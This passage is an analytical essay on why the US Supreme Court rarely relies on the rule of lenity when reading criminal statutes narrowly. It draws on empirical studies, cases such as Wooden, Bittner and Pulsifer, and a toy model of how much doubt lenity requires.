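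Johnson counted a law as a "penal statute" if it defines what conduct leads to a criminal or civil penalty, or if it increases the penalty. His cases therefore include five that were not criminal, four about deportation and one about fines for failing to report foreign bank accounts. He left out disputes about restitution, a statute's jurisdictional element, and reducing a sentence already imposed.

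For these 43 cases he went through 141 briefs from the parties, 236 amicus briefs from outside groups and about 3,300 pages of transcript. He counts 83 opinions, but his breakdown of 43 majority or plurality opinions, 29 concurrences and 21 dissents adds up to 93. The error doesn't affect his findings on lenity, which he lists case by case.

He called a construction narrow if it was close to the narrower of the readings the parties proposed. This avoids having to decide a statute's natural scope, but it makes the label depend on what the parties argue. If a defendant proposes an extreme reading and the Court adopts a moderate one, it is unclear whether the result counts as narrow. A narrow construction also doesn't always favor the defendant. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the defendant wanted the broad reading because he hoped the Court would strike down the law for restricting too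 much speech. The Court chose the government's narrow reading, and he lost.

The Court adopted a narrow construction in 27 cases and a broad one in 16. The defendant had asked for the narrow reading in all of the 27 except *Hansen*, so defendants got the reading they wanted in 26 of the 43 cases, or 60 per cent.

Johnson then searched only the 27 narrow cases for substantive canons. In the other 16, justices may have rejected lenity or relied on it in dissent, but lenity didn't decide any of those cases, because the majority adopted the harsher reading.

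In 21 of the 27 narrow cases, where the Court adopted the reading lenity favours, someone raised lenity in a brief or at oral argument. No other canon came up as often. The Court's lead opinion (the majority or plurality opinion) invoked lenity in three of the narrow cases and firmly relied on it in none. Johnson's data make it hard to believe that justices seldom used lenity in these ten terms because it was seldom available, a possibility Krishnakumar's figures had left open.

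The justices sometimes raised lenity themselves. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), a case about the reach of a federal identity theft law, Alito, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson all brought it up at oral argument. Sotomayor read the law narrowly in her majority opinion but did not invoke lenity.

Johnson counted the Court as relying on a canon only if it was definitely part of the basis for the holding, rather than an afterthought or corroboration of a conclusion the Court had already reached. He applied this test fairly generously, which makes his result more meaningful. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), about doctors accused of unlawfully prescribing opioids, the majority relied mainly on the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind. It added that vague language in the regulations "support[ed]" the same reading. Johnson counted the Court as relying on both the presumption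 and the concern about vagueness. Lenity did not play even that supporting role in any of the cases he studied.

The count of none out of 43 is complete for those ten terms, but it is a less reliable guide to future cases. If the Court had a one in 20 chance of relying on lenity in each case, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance that it would never do so in 43 cases.

Johnson reports a figure that appears much higher, from Intisar Rabb, a law professor who found that the Court applied lenity in "about one-third" of cases from 2005 to 2017. Part of the difference arises because Rabb included opinions that used lenity only to supplement other reasons. The choice of cases may explain the rest. If Rabb's figure covers only cases in which any justice discussed lenity, it fits well with Krishnakumar's count of three majority or plurality opinions out of a total of ten. A third of all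 criminal cases would be hard to reconcile with that count, since Krishnakumar's three opinions spanned six and a half years.

### *Burrage*, *Yates* and *Van Buren*

The three lead opinions in which Johnson found lenity show how little the word can mean when it appears.

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man sold heroin to a long-time drug user, who took several drugs and died. Federal law imposes a 20-year minimum sentence on a dealer if death "results from" the use of the drug. Experts could not say that the buyer would have lived without the heroin, so the Court had to decide whether the minimum applied if the heroin had only contributed to his death. Scalia, writing for the majority, spent about seven pages on the ordinary meaning of "results from". He concluded that the minimum applied only if the buyer would not have died without the heroin.

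In *Burrage*, Scalia mentioned lenity only after finding that the ordinary meaning favoured the defendant. Especially with a criminal statute, he wrote, the Court could not adopt a meaning "different from its ordinary, accepted meaning, and that disfavors the defendant". A textualist would have kept to the ordinary meaning in a tax case too. Lenity reinforced a reading Scalia had already reached, whereas in *Santos* he had said that the ordinary meaning could not settle the matter and lenity had to.

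*Yates v. United States* (2015) was a closer case. A commercial fisherman caught undersized red grouper, and an official ordered him to keep them as evidence. He told a crew member to throw them overboard instead. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. The lower courts readily held that a fish counts as a "tangible object".

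Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four justices, thought the phrase covered only objects used to record or preserve information. She argued from the neighbouring words, the structure and title of the statute, and its legislative history. Near the end of her 18-page opinion, she included one paragraph on lenity, saying the rule would support her reading if any doubt remained. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote and relied only on the usual textual tools. The other four justices, in a dissent by Justice Kagan, thought the ordinary meaning plainly covered fish.

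Of all Johnson's cases, *Yates* looks most like a tie. The justices split five to four on the result, and the five in the majority did not agree on the reasons. That made it a good candidate, in those ten terms, for a decision explicitly based on lenity, but Ginsburg used lenity only as a backup argument.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database, which he was allowed to use but not for that purpose. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to exceed one's "authorized access" to a computer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a majority of six, held that the Act covers people who enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are entitled to see. She added that the government's reading would turn millions of ordinary computer users into criminals.

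Van Buren had argued that these consequences were a reason to apply lenity. Barrett disagreed, because "the text, context, and structure" were enough to decide the case. Johnson still counts the case as invoking lenity, though not as relying on it. That seems generous, since he doesn't count *Esquivel-Quintana v. Sessions* (2017), a deportation case in which the Court also adopted the narrow reading and turned down an argument from lenity. If he had left out *Van Buren* too, he would have counted two invocations of lenity in ten terms, one of them conditional.

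In all three opinions, the author had reached the narrow reading by other arguments before bringing lenity up.

### Lenity beside the other canons

Johnson made the same count for four other canons that favour narrow readings of penal statutes. He divided constitutional avoidance into two canons, one for cases where the concern was that the law was too vague and one for cases with another constitutional concern, such as free speech. The third, the federalism presumption, is that Congress does not mean to take over areas of law that traditionally belong to the states. The fourth is the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind, even if the statute doesn't mention one.

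| Canon | Narrow cases in which someone raised it | Lead opinion invoked it | Lead opinion firmly relied on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenity | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Vagueness avoidance | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Other constitutional avoidance | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Federalism presumption | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Guilty-mind presumption | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The last column almost reverses the order of the first. People raised lenity about four times as often as the guilty-mind presumption, but the Court never relied on lenity and relied on the presumption three times.

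Lawyers raise these canons under different conditions, so these numbers don't measure how persuasive each one is. The guilty-mind presumption helps only if the dispute is about what the defendant knew or intended, which may then be the central issue in the case. Lenity fits almost any criminal statute, and a lawyer can add a paragraph on it to the end of a brief with very little effort. An argument that lawyers make in nearly every case, including weak ones, will have a low success rate even if judges take it seriously. That can explain why the Court invoked lenity in a small share of the cases where it came up. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the Court never firmly relied on it, in cases that the defendant nearly always won.

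Johnson's boundary between lenity and vagueness avoidance matters more. He classed any discussion of vague or sweeping language as vagueness avoidance, which the Court has never formally recognised as a separate canon. One of his three examples of firm reliance on it is *Marinello v. United States* (2018), a tax case. The majority said the Court had traditionally shown restraint in reading criminal laws, out of respect for Congress's role and concern that people should have "fair warning" of what is illegal. Those are also the two standard justifications for lenity. Another reader could call *Marinello* a lenity decision in all but name, which would bring the total for the ten terms to one. That would still be very few, but the gap between lenity and vagueness avoidance would be smaller.

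Johnson reports that the Court relied firmly on at least one canon in eight of the 27 narrow cases. The number may be nine by his own standard, because his discussion of individual cases includes a fraud case, *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), that his main table leaves out. In the other 18 or 19, the Court justified its reading by the ordinary meaning of the particular statute. He calls these decisions "ad hoc", meaning that they give lower courts no general rule for reading other criminal laws narrowly.

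### White-collar crime and street crime

The rule may also help some defendants more than others. In *Collar Correction for Lenity*, Corriston compared fraud cases with cases about crimes like burglary, using a selection of theft-related cases since 1990. The Court was more likely than not to invoke lenity for white-collar defendants and to reject it for the rest. Corriston thinks judges' sympathies can influence the outcome because nobody has settled how unclear a statute must be before lenity applies. Eskridge, James Brudney and Josh Chafetz raise the same suspicion of a class distinction in their casebook.

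Krishnakumar's appendix fits this to some extent. The two opinions that relied primarily on lenity were about money laundering and corporate fraud. Only dissenters invoked lenity in five cases, four of which involved guns. *James* and *Rodriquez* were about longer sentences for armed repeat offenders, *Dean* was about a gun that went off during a bank robbery, and *Hayes* was about who may own a gun. In the fifth case, *Barber*, prisoners wanted more credit for good behaviour.

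Johnson's more recent cases give the idea less support. The Court read the statute narrowly in eight of 12 white-collar cases (67 per cent) and nine of 16 firearms cases (56 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce with numbers this small. It also read the statute narrowly in all three drug cases. The clearest endorsement of lenity in a majority opinion during those terms came in *Burrage*, a case about a heroin dealer. Both findings could be right, because Corriston's cases go back much further and cover only theft-related crime. But a bias in the use of lenity can't explain much about recent outcomes if the Court was not relying on lenity for either group.

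### More wins for defendants, no more reliance on lenity

Defendants seem to have done better over the period. The Court sided with them less than 40 per cent of the time from 1984 to 2006, if the casebook's figure covers all criminal cases. Krishnakumar's figure for the next three years was 56 per cent, and the rate in Johnson's cases was 60 per cent for 2013 to 2023. The exact size of the change means little, because the cases in the three counts were selected differently and the Court chooses which appeals to hear.

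The shift is sharper within Johnson's ten terms. In the first seven, the Court adopted 16 narrow constructions and 15 broad ones. In the last three, it adopted 11 narrow constructions and one broad one. If lenity had caused this shift, it should have become more prominent in the later opinions. But even by Johnson's generous count, *Van Buren* was the only lead opinion in those last three terms to mention lenity in support of a narrow reading, and in it Barrett said she didn't need lenity.

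Johnson considers two other possible causes: the arrival of four new justices between 2017 and 2022, and better defence lawyers. Supreme Court specialists from large firms, law school clinics and similar institutions argued for the defence in 31 of the 43 cases, including all 12 in the last three terms. Not counting *Hansen*, the Court adopted a narrow reading in 21 of 30 cases with a specialist (70 per cent) and in five of 12 without one (42 per cent). Johnson says he has too few cases to claim that the lawyers made the difference. Specialists also appeared more often after the new justices arrived, so his data can't separate the two explanations.

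Some justices want the Court to rely more on lenity. Johnson found lenity in three concurring opinions, one by Ginsburg in *Burrage* and two by Justice Neil Gorsuch. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), the Court decided that a man who broke into ten storage units in one evening did so on a single "occasion", so the burglaries did not trigger a longer sentence for repeat offenders. Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it through lenity, and Sotomayor joined his opinion.

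The following year, Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion in *Bittner v. United States*. Bittner had failed to file annual reports of his foreign bank accounts for several years, and the government wanted to fine him separately for each account the reports should have listed. Gorsuch held that the law allowed one fine for each missing report. He also argued that lenity required the same answer, but only Jackson joined that section, so it was not part of the Court's opinion. The other three justices in the majority joined only the textual analysis. *Bittner* is probably the clearest evidence in the record that lenity can favour the winning side and have the support of the opinion's author without becoming a reason for the decision.

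### After the 2022 Term

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2025 that the justices had continued to limit the reach of particular criminal laws over the previous three terms. The report also discusses cases that defendants lost, and its examples are meant to be representative, not a complete count. It therefore doesn't establish whether narrow readings are still as common as they were in Johnson's last three terms.

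The lenity argument lost again in at least one major case since then. *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) was about a law that lets some drug offenders avoid a mandatory minimum sentence. To qualify, a defendant must not have more than four criminal history points, a previous three-point offence, "and" a previous two-point violent offence. Mark Pulsifer had the first two but not the third. He argued that the law excluded only people with all three, while the government argued that any one was enough to disqualify a defendant.

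Kagan, writing for the majority, acknowledged that there were "two grammatically permissible readings" but ruled for the government, partly because Pulsifer's reading would make the first condition pointless, since anyone with both of the listed offences would already have more than four points. She then refused to apply lenity because she did not find the provision "genuinely ambiguous". Gorsuch dissented, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, the same two justices who had supported him in *Wooden* and *Bittner*. He thought there was at least a reasonable doubt about which reading was better, and that this was enough for the defendant to win.

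Under Krishnakumar's rules, *Pulsifer* would add one dissent to the count and no majority opinion, as *Barber* did in 2010. The disagreement about how much doubt lenity requires goes back decades and continued after *Pulsifer*. In December 2025, Harawa wrote in *Reviving lenity* that the Court had still not said which standard lower courts should use.

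## Why lenity seldom has the last word

The main reason lenity seldom decides a case is that courts reach it last. In *Pulsifer*, Kagan used the statute's structure to choose between two grammatical readings, and then saw no real ambiguity left for lenity to resolve. Most other steps in reading a statute can also resolve the ambiguity before a court reaches lenity.

### How the earlier steps remove the doubt

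*Wooden* and *Bittner*, the cases about the storage units and the foreign bank accounts, show how this happens. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), more than a decade in prison depended on the meaning of the word "occasion". William Wooden had pleaded guilty to ten burglaries, one for each unit he and three others broke into one evening in 1997. In 2014 a police officer saw guns in his house, and as a felon he could not lawfully keep them. The usual maximum for that crime was ten years, and the probation office first recommended about two. But the Armed Career Criminal Act sets a 15-year minimum for people with three violent felonies "committed on occasions different from one another". The trial judge decided that each burglary was a separate occasion and sentenced Wooden to almost 16 years.

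The law at issue in the Supreme Court case *Bittner v. United States* (2023) allowed a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation that was not deliberate. Alexandru Bittner's late reports covered five years and 272 accounts. He could be fined up to $50,000 if each report counted as one violation, or up to $2.72 million if each account did.

Judges normally start with the text, though they don't all work in the same order. Kagan, writing for the majority in *Wooden*, asked how an ordinary person would describe the burglaries. She concluded that such a person would say Wooden burgled ten units on one occasion, just as a wedding is one occasion even though the ceremony comes before the dinner and the dancing. In *Bittner*, Gorsuch pointed out that the section that creates the duty requires people to file reports and never uses the word "account".

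Language canons can then reverse an argument. Congress had tied the fines for some deliberate violations to individual accounts, and the government inferred that Congress meant to do the same for accidental ones. Gorsuch used the canon *expressio unius* to reach the opposite conclusion. When Congress includes particular words in one section and omits them from the next, courts normally assume that it meant something different.

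Kagan found more support in the statute's structure. The Armed Career Criminal Act requires three felonies and three occasions. People can rarely commit two burglaries at the same instant, so if every burglary were its own occasion, the occasions requirement would almost never matter.

Precedent can provide evidence of usage or settle the meaning. Kagan quoted earlier Supreme Court opinions that used "on one occasion" to describe several crimes in a row. In *Percoco v. United States* (2023), a fraud case, the Court took its narrow reading from its earlier interpretation of the same law in *Skilling*.

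Some judges also look at history. Congress added the words about occasions in 1988, after a court had applied the Act to a man whose robbery convictions all came from one night in one restaurant. The government had already conceded in the Supreme Court that this was a mistake. Barrett, Thomas and Alito did not join the part of Kagan's opinion about this history, but they joined her analysis of the text, so they did not need lenity either.

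Eight justices accepted the textual analysis in *Wooden*, including Sotomayor, who wants lenity to have a larger role. She wrote that the rule could decide "a closer case" but thought this one was clear. Yet the Courts of Appeals had disagreed about the meaning of "occasion," and every judge who had heard Wooden's case before it reached the Supreme Court had ruled against him. How much doubt remains when a court reaches lenity therefore depends partly on who is judging.

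Even if some doubt remains, many opinions say that lenity applies only to a "grievous" ambiguity. Harawa traces that phrase to *Huddleston v. United States* (1974), in which the Court offered little explanation for it. He adds that every federal court of appeals has used both this standard and an easier one that requires only a reasonable doubt.

Courts used to apply lenity much earlier in interpreting a statute. In *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), a sailor had killed someone on a river in China, and the statute punished manslaughter on the "high seas". Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that the government's broader reading had some force, but he refused to extend a criminal law beyond its plain words. Under the older approach, as Johnson describes it, a court identified the plausible readings and chose the narrowest.

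Attitudes toward lenity began to change in the mid-nineteenth century, and many state legislatures abolished the rule because they thought it interfered with criminal policy. *Major-Questions Lenity* (Johnson 2025) dates the Supreme Court's own break with the tradition to nearly a century ago. Since then, judges have usually tried to resolve a statute's ambiguity first and turned to the narrower reading only if they failed. *Unified Approach to Lenity* (Shadgett 2022) calls this two-step method the "modern" approach.

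### A model of the threshold

A toy model illustrates how much lenity's effect depends on the amount of doubt it requires. Let *p* be the court's confidence, after using its other interpretive tools, that the broader reading is right. Without lenity, the court adopts the broader reading if *p* is above 0.5. Lenity raises that threshold to *t*.

Lenity therefore changes the outcome only when *p* is between 0.5 and *t*. The defendant wins anyway below 0.5, and the government still wins above *t*. Lenity is close to a tie-breaker if *t* is 0.55, but the government has to remove nearly all the doubt if *t* is 0.9.

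The share of outcomes that lenity changes also depends on how *p* varies from case to case. If *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share is *t* minus 0.5. But the Supreme Court picks hard cases, so its confidence might be spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. If *t* is 0.55, lenity would then change one eighth of outcomes. The third row of the table assumes that the other tools work so well that *p* never falls between 0.3 and 0.7.

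| Spread of *p* | Outcomes changed if *t* = 0.55 | Outcomes changed if *t* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 5 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| Evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | 12.5 in 100 | 50 in 100 |
| Evenly over 0 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 | 0 in 100 | 33 in 100 |

In the hard cases in the second row, the government never wins at a threshold of 0.9, because the court is never more than 70 per cent confident in the broader reading. In the well-resolved cases in the third row, lenity as a tie-breaker never changes an outcome, but a demanding version still changes a third of them.

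Johnson found no firm reliance on lenity in 43 cases. If those cases were like the second row and *t* were 0.55, lenity would have changed about five outcomes, and the chance of its changing none would have been about 0.3 per cent. A justice who thought the broader reading was better would have needed lenity or another canon to justify ruling for the defendant, so such a change would have been hard to hide. Perhaps few cases were still close after the justices had used their other tools, or perhaps the justices required something even nearer to a perfect tie. Their opinions may also have made the text sound clearer than they had found it.

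The model also explains why the Court so rarely gives lenity as its reason for ruling for the defendant. A justice who already thinks the narrow reading is better doesn't need lenity, so it can change only the votes of justices who lean towards the government.

### Kavanaugh and Gorsuch on how much doubt is enough

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined all of Kagan's opinion in *Wooden* but wrote separately to defend lenity's small role. In his view, a court should use every other tool of interpretation before applying lenity, even when a law is hard to decipher, and a court that does so will almost always find a best reading. He concluded that lenity "rarely if ever plays a role". He quoted the law professor Dan Kahan, who wrote in 1994 that if lenity always comes last, "it should essentially come in never".

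He also opposed making the rule easier to trigger. He wrote that ambiguity is "in the eye of the beholder", so judges would disagree about when lenity applied and treat similar defendants differently. He shared Gorsuch's concern that people should have fair notice of what is criminal, but preferred to protect them with the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind.

Gorsuch thought Kagan's opinion had not removed the doubt. She had told lower courts to weigh the timing, location and similarity of the crimes. He asked what they should do with a person who sells drugs to the same undercover officer twice, an hour apart, on the same corner. The location and type of crime suggest one occasion, but the gap in time might suggest two. He argued that even in Wooden's own case, the majority had resolved the uncertain points about time and place in Wooden's favour. He thought lenity explained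 that result better than the factors did.

Gorsuch would apply lenity whenever there is a reasonable doubt about what a law means. He criticized the stricter standard, which requires "grievous" ambiguity, by imagining a sheriff who seizes your home under a loosely written law. A judge agrees that the law is ambiguous but lets the sheriff keep the house because the ambiguity isn't grievous. Gorsuch argued that this standard had no basis in the Court's early cases, which used a reasonable-doubt standard. In *Huddleston*, the Court had found no ambiguity, so its remark about grievous ambiguity had not affected the result.

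In terms of the model, Gorsuch would make lenity decide more cases by raising *t* and by stopping the court from using some of the tools that move *p*. If the ordinary tools leave the answer unclear, he wrote, "[t]he next step is to lenity," not to legislative history or to a purpose that Congress never put into words.

Kavanaugh's prediction about how often doubt remains fits the Court's record better, since the majority has kept finding a best reading. But that record comes from justices who mostly shared his view of when to stop looking for one. His worry about inconsistency also applies to his own standard, because judges still have to decide which ambiguities are grievous. If hard cases cluster around even odds, more of them would fall near a threshold just above 0.5 than near a threshold of 0.9.

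In *Bittner*, Gorsuch had a chance to write about lenity for the Court, but he had already found for the defendant on the text. He had also cited the government's guidance to the public and the history of the penalties, which Congress had amended in 1986 and 2004, and noted that the government's reading could expose careless filers to larger fines than deliberate ones. By then, the five justices in the majority thought the narrow reading was best, so lenity could not have changed their votes.

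Lenity could have changed only the four dissenters' votes. Sotomayor was one of them, although she had supported Gorsuch's account of lenity a year earlier. She may have thought that the law clearly favoured the government, or that lenity did not apply to a civil fine. Either way, a justice who supports a stronger rule of lenity will not necessarily vote for the defendant.

### Testing four explanations

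Johnson offers four possible reasons why the Court reads criminal statutes narrowly without relying on lenity: lenity conflicts with textualism, it applies only when a statute is ambiguous, relying on it can lose an opinion votes, and a strong version would limit the justices' discretion in later cases. More than one could be true, but each would produce a different pattern.

Textualism does not seem to be the main reason. In Johnson's narrow-construction cases, the Court was much readier to rely on the guilty-mind and federalism presumptions than on ordinary constitutional avoidance or lenity. This is almost the reverse of what textualism would predict. Textualists should be most reluctant to use canons that can override the natural meaning of a text, and less bothered by lenity as a tie-breaker. Before she became a judge, Barrett argued that a textualist can legitimately use a substantive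 canon to choose between equally plausible readings.

Textualism may have added to the Court's reluctance to apply lenity, but the timing also counts against it as the main cause. Johnson says that a majority of the Court has taken a weak view of lenity ever since Justice Felix Frankfurter joined it in 1939, decades before modern textualism began. Those earlier judges thought that strict readings of criminal laws frustrated what the legislature wanted.

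The ambiguity trigger fits the differences between canons much better. A court applies the guilty-mind and federalism presumptions at the start, while it is still working out what the text means, and the government then has to overcome them. It applies lenity and ordinary constitutional avoidance only to whatever ambiguity is left at the end. The Court relied on the two presumptions in six of the 14 instances in which someone raised them (43 per cent), and on the other two canons in one of 34 (3 per cent). The gap is large, though it arises partly because lawyers raise lenity in almost any criminal case.

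Vagueness avoidance falls in between, at 20 per cent, which Johnson explains by distinguishing vagueness from ambiguity. An ambiguous word has a few distinct meanings, as "proceeds" can mean receipts or profits, and context often shows which one Congress intended. A vague word has a fairly clear meaning but uncertain edges. For example, a dictionary definition can't settle whether two drug sales an hour apart are one "occasion" or two. The usual tools are worse at removing this kind of doubt, so more of it remains for a canon that applies to vagueness to resolve.

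The trigger can't be the whole explanation, because its strictness depends on the judges who decide whether a text is ambiguous. The Court has changed how often it relies on a canon without changing the trigger. Between 2006 and 2012, it often relied on constitutional avoidance, and critics accused it of rewriting plain statutes. From 2013 it relied on that canon much less, although the justices still said it applied only to ambiguous texts.

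The need for votes probably explains some of the silence about lenity in majority opinions. If a colleague objects to a draft's reliance on lenity, the easiest solution is to take it out, and the published opinion will show no sign of it. In *Bittner*, Gorsuch kept the argument and lost three of his five votes for that section. On this explanation, lenity should carry more weight in dissents and concurrences, where the writer has no majority to protect. But Krishnakumar found nine such opinions that invoked lenity between 2006 and 2012, and she coded none as relying primarily on it. Gorsuch's concurrence in *Wooden* is different, so this explanation may matter more now that some justices openly want a stronger rule.

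The evidence for the fourth explanation comes mostly from cases that defendants lost. A strong rule of lenity would have made it harder to rule against unsympathetic defendants or to read gun laws broadly. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), six justices, including Sotomayor and Ginsburg, refused to apply lenity and broadly read a sentencing law for people with earlier convictions for sexual abuse. In two other cases, several justices who often sided with defendants broadly read the ban on guns for people convicted of domestic violence.

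Kagan's opinions show how much room the current rule leaves judges. Dissenting in *Lockhart*, she wrote that lenity should at least tip the scales for the defendant. Two years earlier, in *Abramski v. United States* (2014), she had written the majority opinion against a man who bought a gun for someone else who could lawfully own one. Scalia complained in dissent that the majority had discussed lenity only in a footnote. If lenity had no role in such a clear case, he wrote in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Part II-C of Bittner*, "we ought to stop pretending it is a genuine part of our jurisprudence".

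None of this proves that the justices were protecting their discretion. Kagan may have found one statute clear and the other ambiguous. The Court has also accepted the guilty-mind presumption, a general rule that favours defendants, although it covers fewer disputes than a strong rule of lenity would and so limits the justices' discretion less. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), seven justices joined an opinion that relied on the presumption to narrow a gun law.

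The comparison between canons therefore best supports the ambiguity trigger as the immediate reason lenity seldom decides cases. Discretion and the need for votes better explain why the justices have not changed the trigger. A weak rule hardly restricts them in later cases, and a majority would have to agree on a replacement.

### Precedent and practical consequences

The justices rely heavily on precedent instead of lenity. In her earlier study, Krishnakumar found precedent in more than half of the opinions that did not cite the text, and substantive canons in far fewer. Precedent helps an opinion's author get five votes, because justices who disagree about lenity can usually agree that the Court should follow its own decisions.

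Some of that precedent began with a canon. The Court relied on one in *Skilling*, for example, and later followed *Skilling* in *Percoco*. A substantive canon may therefore influence a line of cases more than its number of appearances suggests. Lenity has had less of this influence in recent decades because so few majority opinions have rested on it.

Practical consequences are the other main alternative. In *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation*, Krishnakumar (2026) examined 667 statutory cases the Court decided between January 2006 and June 2022. At least one justice appealed to the consequences of a reading in 352 of them (52.8 per cent). In her earlier study, which covered part of the same period, the equivalent figure for substantive canons was 26 per cent.

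She also judged how much weight the justices gave to these consequences. Of the 505 opinions that mentioned them, 14.5 per cent gave them minimal weight, 63.0 per cent some weight and 22.6 per cent heavy weight. The last group comes to about 114 opinions, or 17 for every 100 cases. In her earlier study, about eight opinions per 100 cases relied primarily on a substantive canon. The comparison is rough because "heavy" and "primary" are different measures, but it suggests that consequences matter more than substantive canons because the justices use them so often, not because they are more likely to be the main reason once raised.

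Krishnakumar classed just 14.7 per cent of the opinions as defensive, meaning that the justices mentioned consequences only to answer a colleague. Textualists also regularly argued from consequences, although textualism in theory rejects policy as a guide to meaning.

Her figures cover every kind of statute, so they don't show how often consequences decided criminal cases. *Van Buren*, the case of the police officer and the licence plate, shows how an argument from consequences can take lenity's place. Barrett declined to rely on lenity, but she gave examples of ordinary people whom the government's reading would make criminals, such as employees who read the news on a work computer and people who use a false name on Facebook. She treated this as evidence of what the statute meant, so it helped remove the doubt before lenity could apply. An argument like this could give a judge who cares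 about fair warning much of what lenity offers.

Lenity and arguments about consequences are still not interchangeable. Thomas, dissenting in *Van Buren*, had alarming examples of his own, such as a scientist who is allowed to see plans for atomic weapons and obtains them to help an unfriendly country. In 41.7 per cent of the divided cases in Krishnakumar's study, opposing opinions offered competing accounts of the consequences. Either side can predict bad results, and the Court has no settled rule about which ones count. Lenity can only help the defendant, and a judge can apply it without guessing whether a narrow or a broad reading would do more harm.

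## What counts of opinions leave out

Supreme Court opinions seldom rest on lenity, but the rule could still change who wins. A justice might find it persuasive and then write about the text instead. Lower courts might use it to settle disputes the Supreme Court never hears, and prosecutors might drop doubtful charges because of it. Two canons could offset each other, so that a justice credits neither in the opinion. The evidence for these possibilities ranges from fairly good to almost none.

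### Votes as well as opinions

A count of opinions that name lenity can miss some uses of the rule, because lawyers don't always call it that. Horton (2021) notes that it also goes by "strict construction" and the "rule of narrow construction". In *Dubin*, the identity theft case, Sotomayor wrote that the Court has "traditionally exercised restraint" in deciding how far a criminal law reaches, which sounds a lot like lenity. She introduced the point with "[i]f more were needed", so her result did not depend on it. A count probably misses few cases because of different labels. Even if all three cases in which Johnson found firm reliance on vagueness avoidance were about lenity, the total would rise only from none to three out of 43.

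Gorsuch thinks lenity also influences justices who never mention it. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), a corruption case about a mayor, he wrote that "lenity is what's at work behind" many of the Court's narrow readings of criminal laws.

Johnson makes a more cautious version of this argument. In 25 of the 27 cases with a narrow reading, a party's brief raised at least one substantive canon, and in 20 of them someone raised one at oral argument. He thinks the canons may have helped persuade the Justices even when the opinion relied only on ordinary meaning. He borrows Eskridge and Frickey's contrast between a chain of reasoning, which fails if one link fails, and a cable, which gets its strength from many threads. The Court's opinions have come to look more like chains of textual argument, but experienced lawyers still write briefs like cables, perhaps because they have learned that the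 extra arguments help.

The briefs are weak evidence, though, because Johnson did not search the 16 cases with a broad reading in the same way. If lawyers raised lenity just as often in those cases, its presence in a brief does not help predict who will win.

The narrow results could also have other causes. The Court may have picked cases in which the government's reading was so aggressive that the text alone defeated it. Defendants may also have had better lawyers, and Johnson's case lists allow a rough check. Leaving out *Hansen*, Supreme Court specialists won a narrow reading in 11 of their 19 cases in the first seven terms (58 per cent) and in 10 of 11 in the last three (91 per cent). Defendants did better even with the same kind of lawyer, so the growing share of specialists cannot explain the whole change. New justices or a different mix of cases would fit better, although chance alone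 would produce a rise this large in the specialists' success rate about one time in 15. Some of the new justices, such as Gorsuch, may also have brought a stronger belief in lenity.

Farnsworth (2005), in *Signatures of Ideology*, studied votes instead of reasons. He split the Court's non-unanimous criminal cases into those about the Constitution and those about statutes or procedural rules, then compared how often each of 28 justices since 1953 had voted for the government in each group. The two rates were close for most justices, and the correlation between them was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Lenity applies to statutes and not to the Constitution, so if it had a strong effect, one might expect justices who usually sided with the government to side with defendants noticeably more often in the statutory cases, but most did not. Farnsworth concludes that when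 the law leaves room for judgment, a justice's own views usually determine the vote.

His figures on lenity fit that conclusion. Between 1994 and 2001, at least one justice raised lenity in 19 cases, and the argument failed in 16 of them. All the justices occasionally joined opinions that endorsed it, usually as the third or fourth argument. Stevens had done so 22 times, and the much more conservative Rehnquist 21 times over the same period.

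Scalia was the exception. He had applied lenity in ten of the last eleven cases in which it was an issue, and he voted for the government less often in statutory cases than in constitutional ones. Farnsworth thinks lenity helps explain the difference. Voting records can hardly give stronger evidence that lenity changed a justice's votes, but Scalia's way of reading statutes may have favoured defendants for other reasons too.

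The high correlation is weaker evidence against lenity's influence than it looks. It would be high even if lenity had moved every justice slightly towards defendants. Lenity also did not apply to most of the cases in Farnsworth's second group, which included disputes about evidence and procedure. He left out unanimous decisions, which made up 37 per cent of the non-constitutional cases. If the most reluctant justices ever sided with defendants because of lenity, they would have done so in those decisions. All three cases in which Breyer endorsed the rule were unanimous.

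### Disputes the Court never hears

Suppose 100 defendants each point to a real ambiguity, and lower courts apply lenity without difficulty in 60 of their cases. The government accepts those losses, and the Supreme Court chooses its cases from the other 40. Because of this selection effect, a study of the Court's opinions might find no reliance on lenity, even though lenity had decided most of the disputes.

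The Court's criminal cases are certainly not typical. Johnson compared the 43 cases in his study with federal offenders from 2015 to 2022.

| Type of crime | Share of Johnson's 43 cases | Share of federal offenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firearms | 37.2% | 11.1% |
| White-collar | 27.9% | 10.9% |
| Immigration | 11.6% | 32.7% |
| Drugs | 7.0% | 29.8% |

Gun cases are common partly because the Courts of Appeals keep disagreeing about the same few sentencing provisions, including the Armed Career Criminal Act. State crimes are almost entirely missing from these counts, although the federal system holds only about 11 per cent of the 1.9 million people in American prisons and jails.

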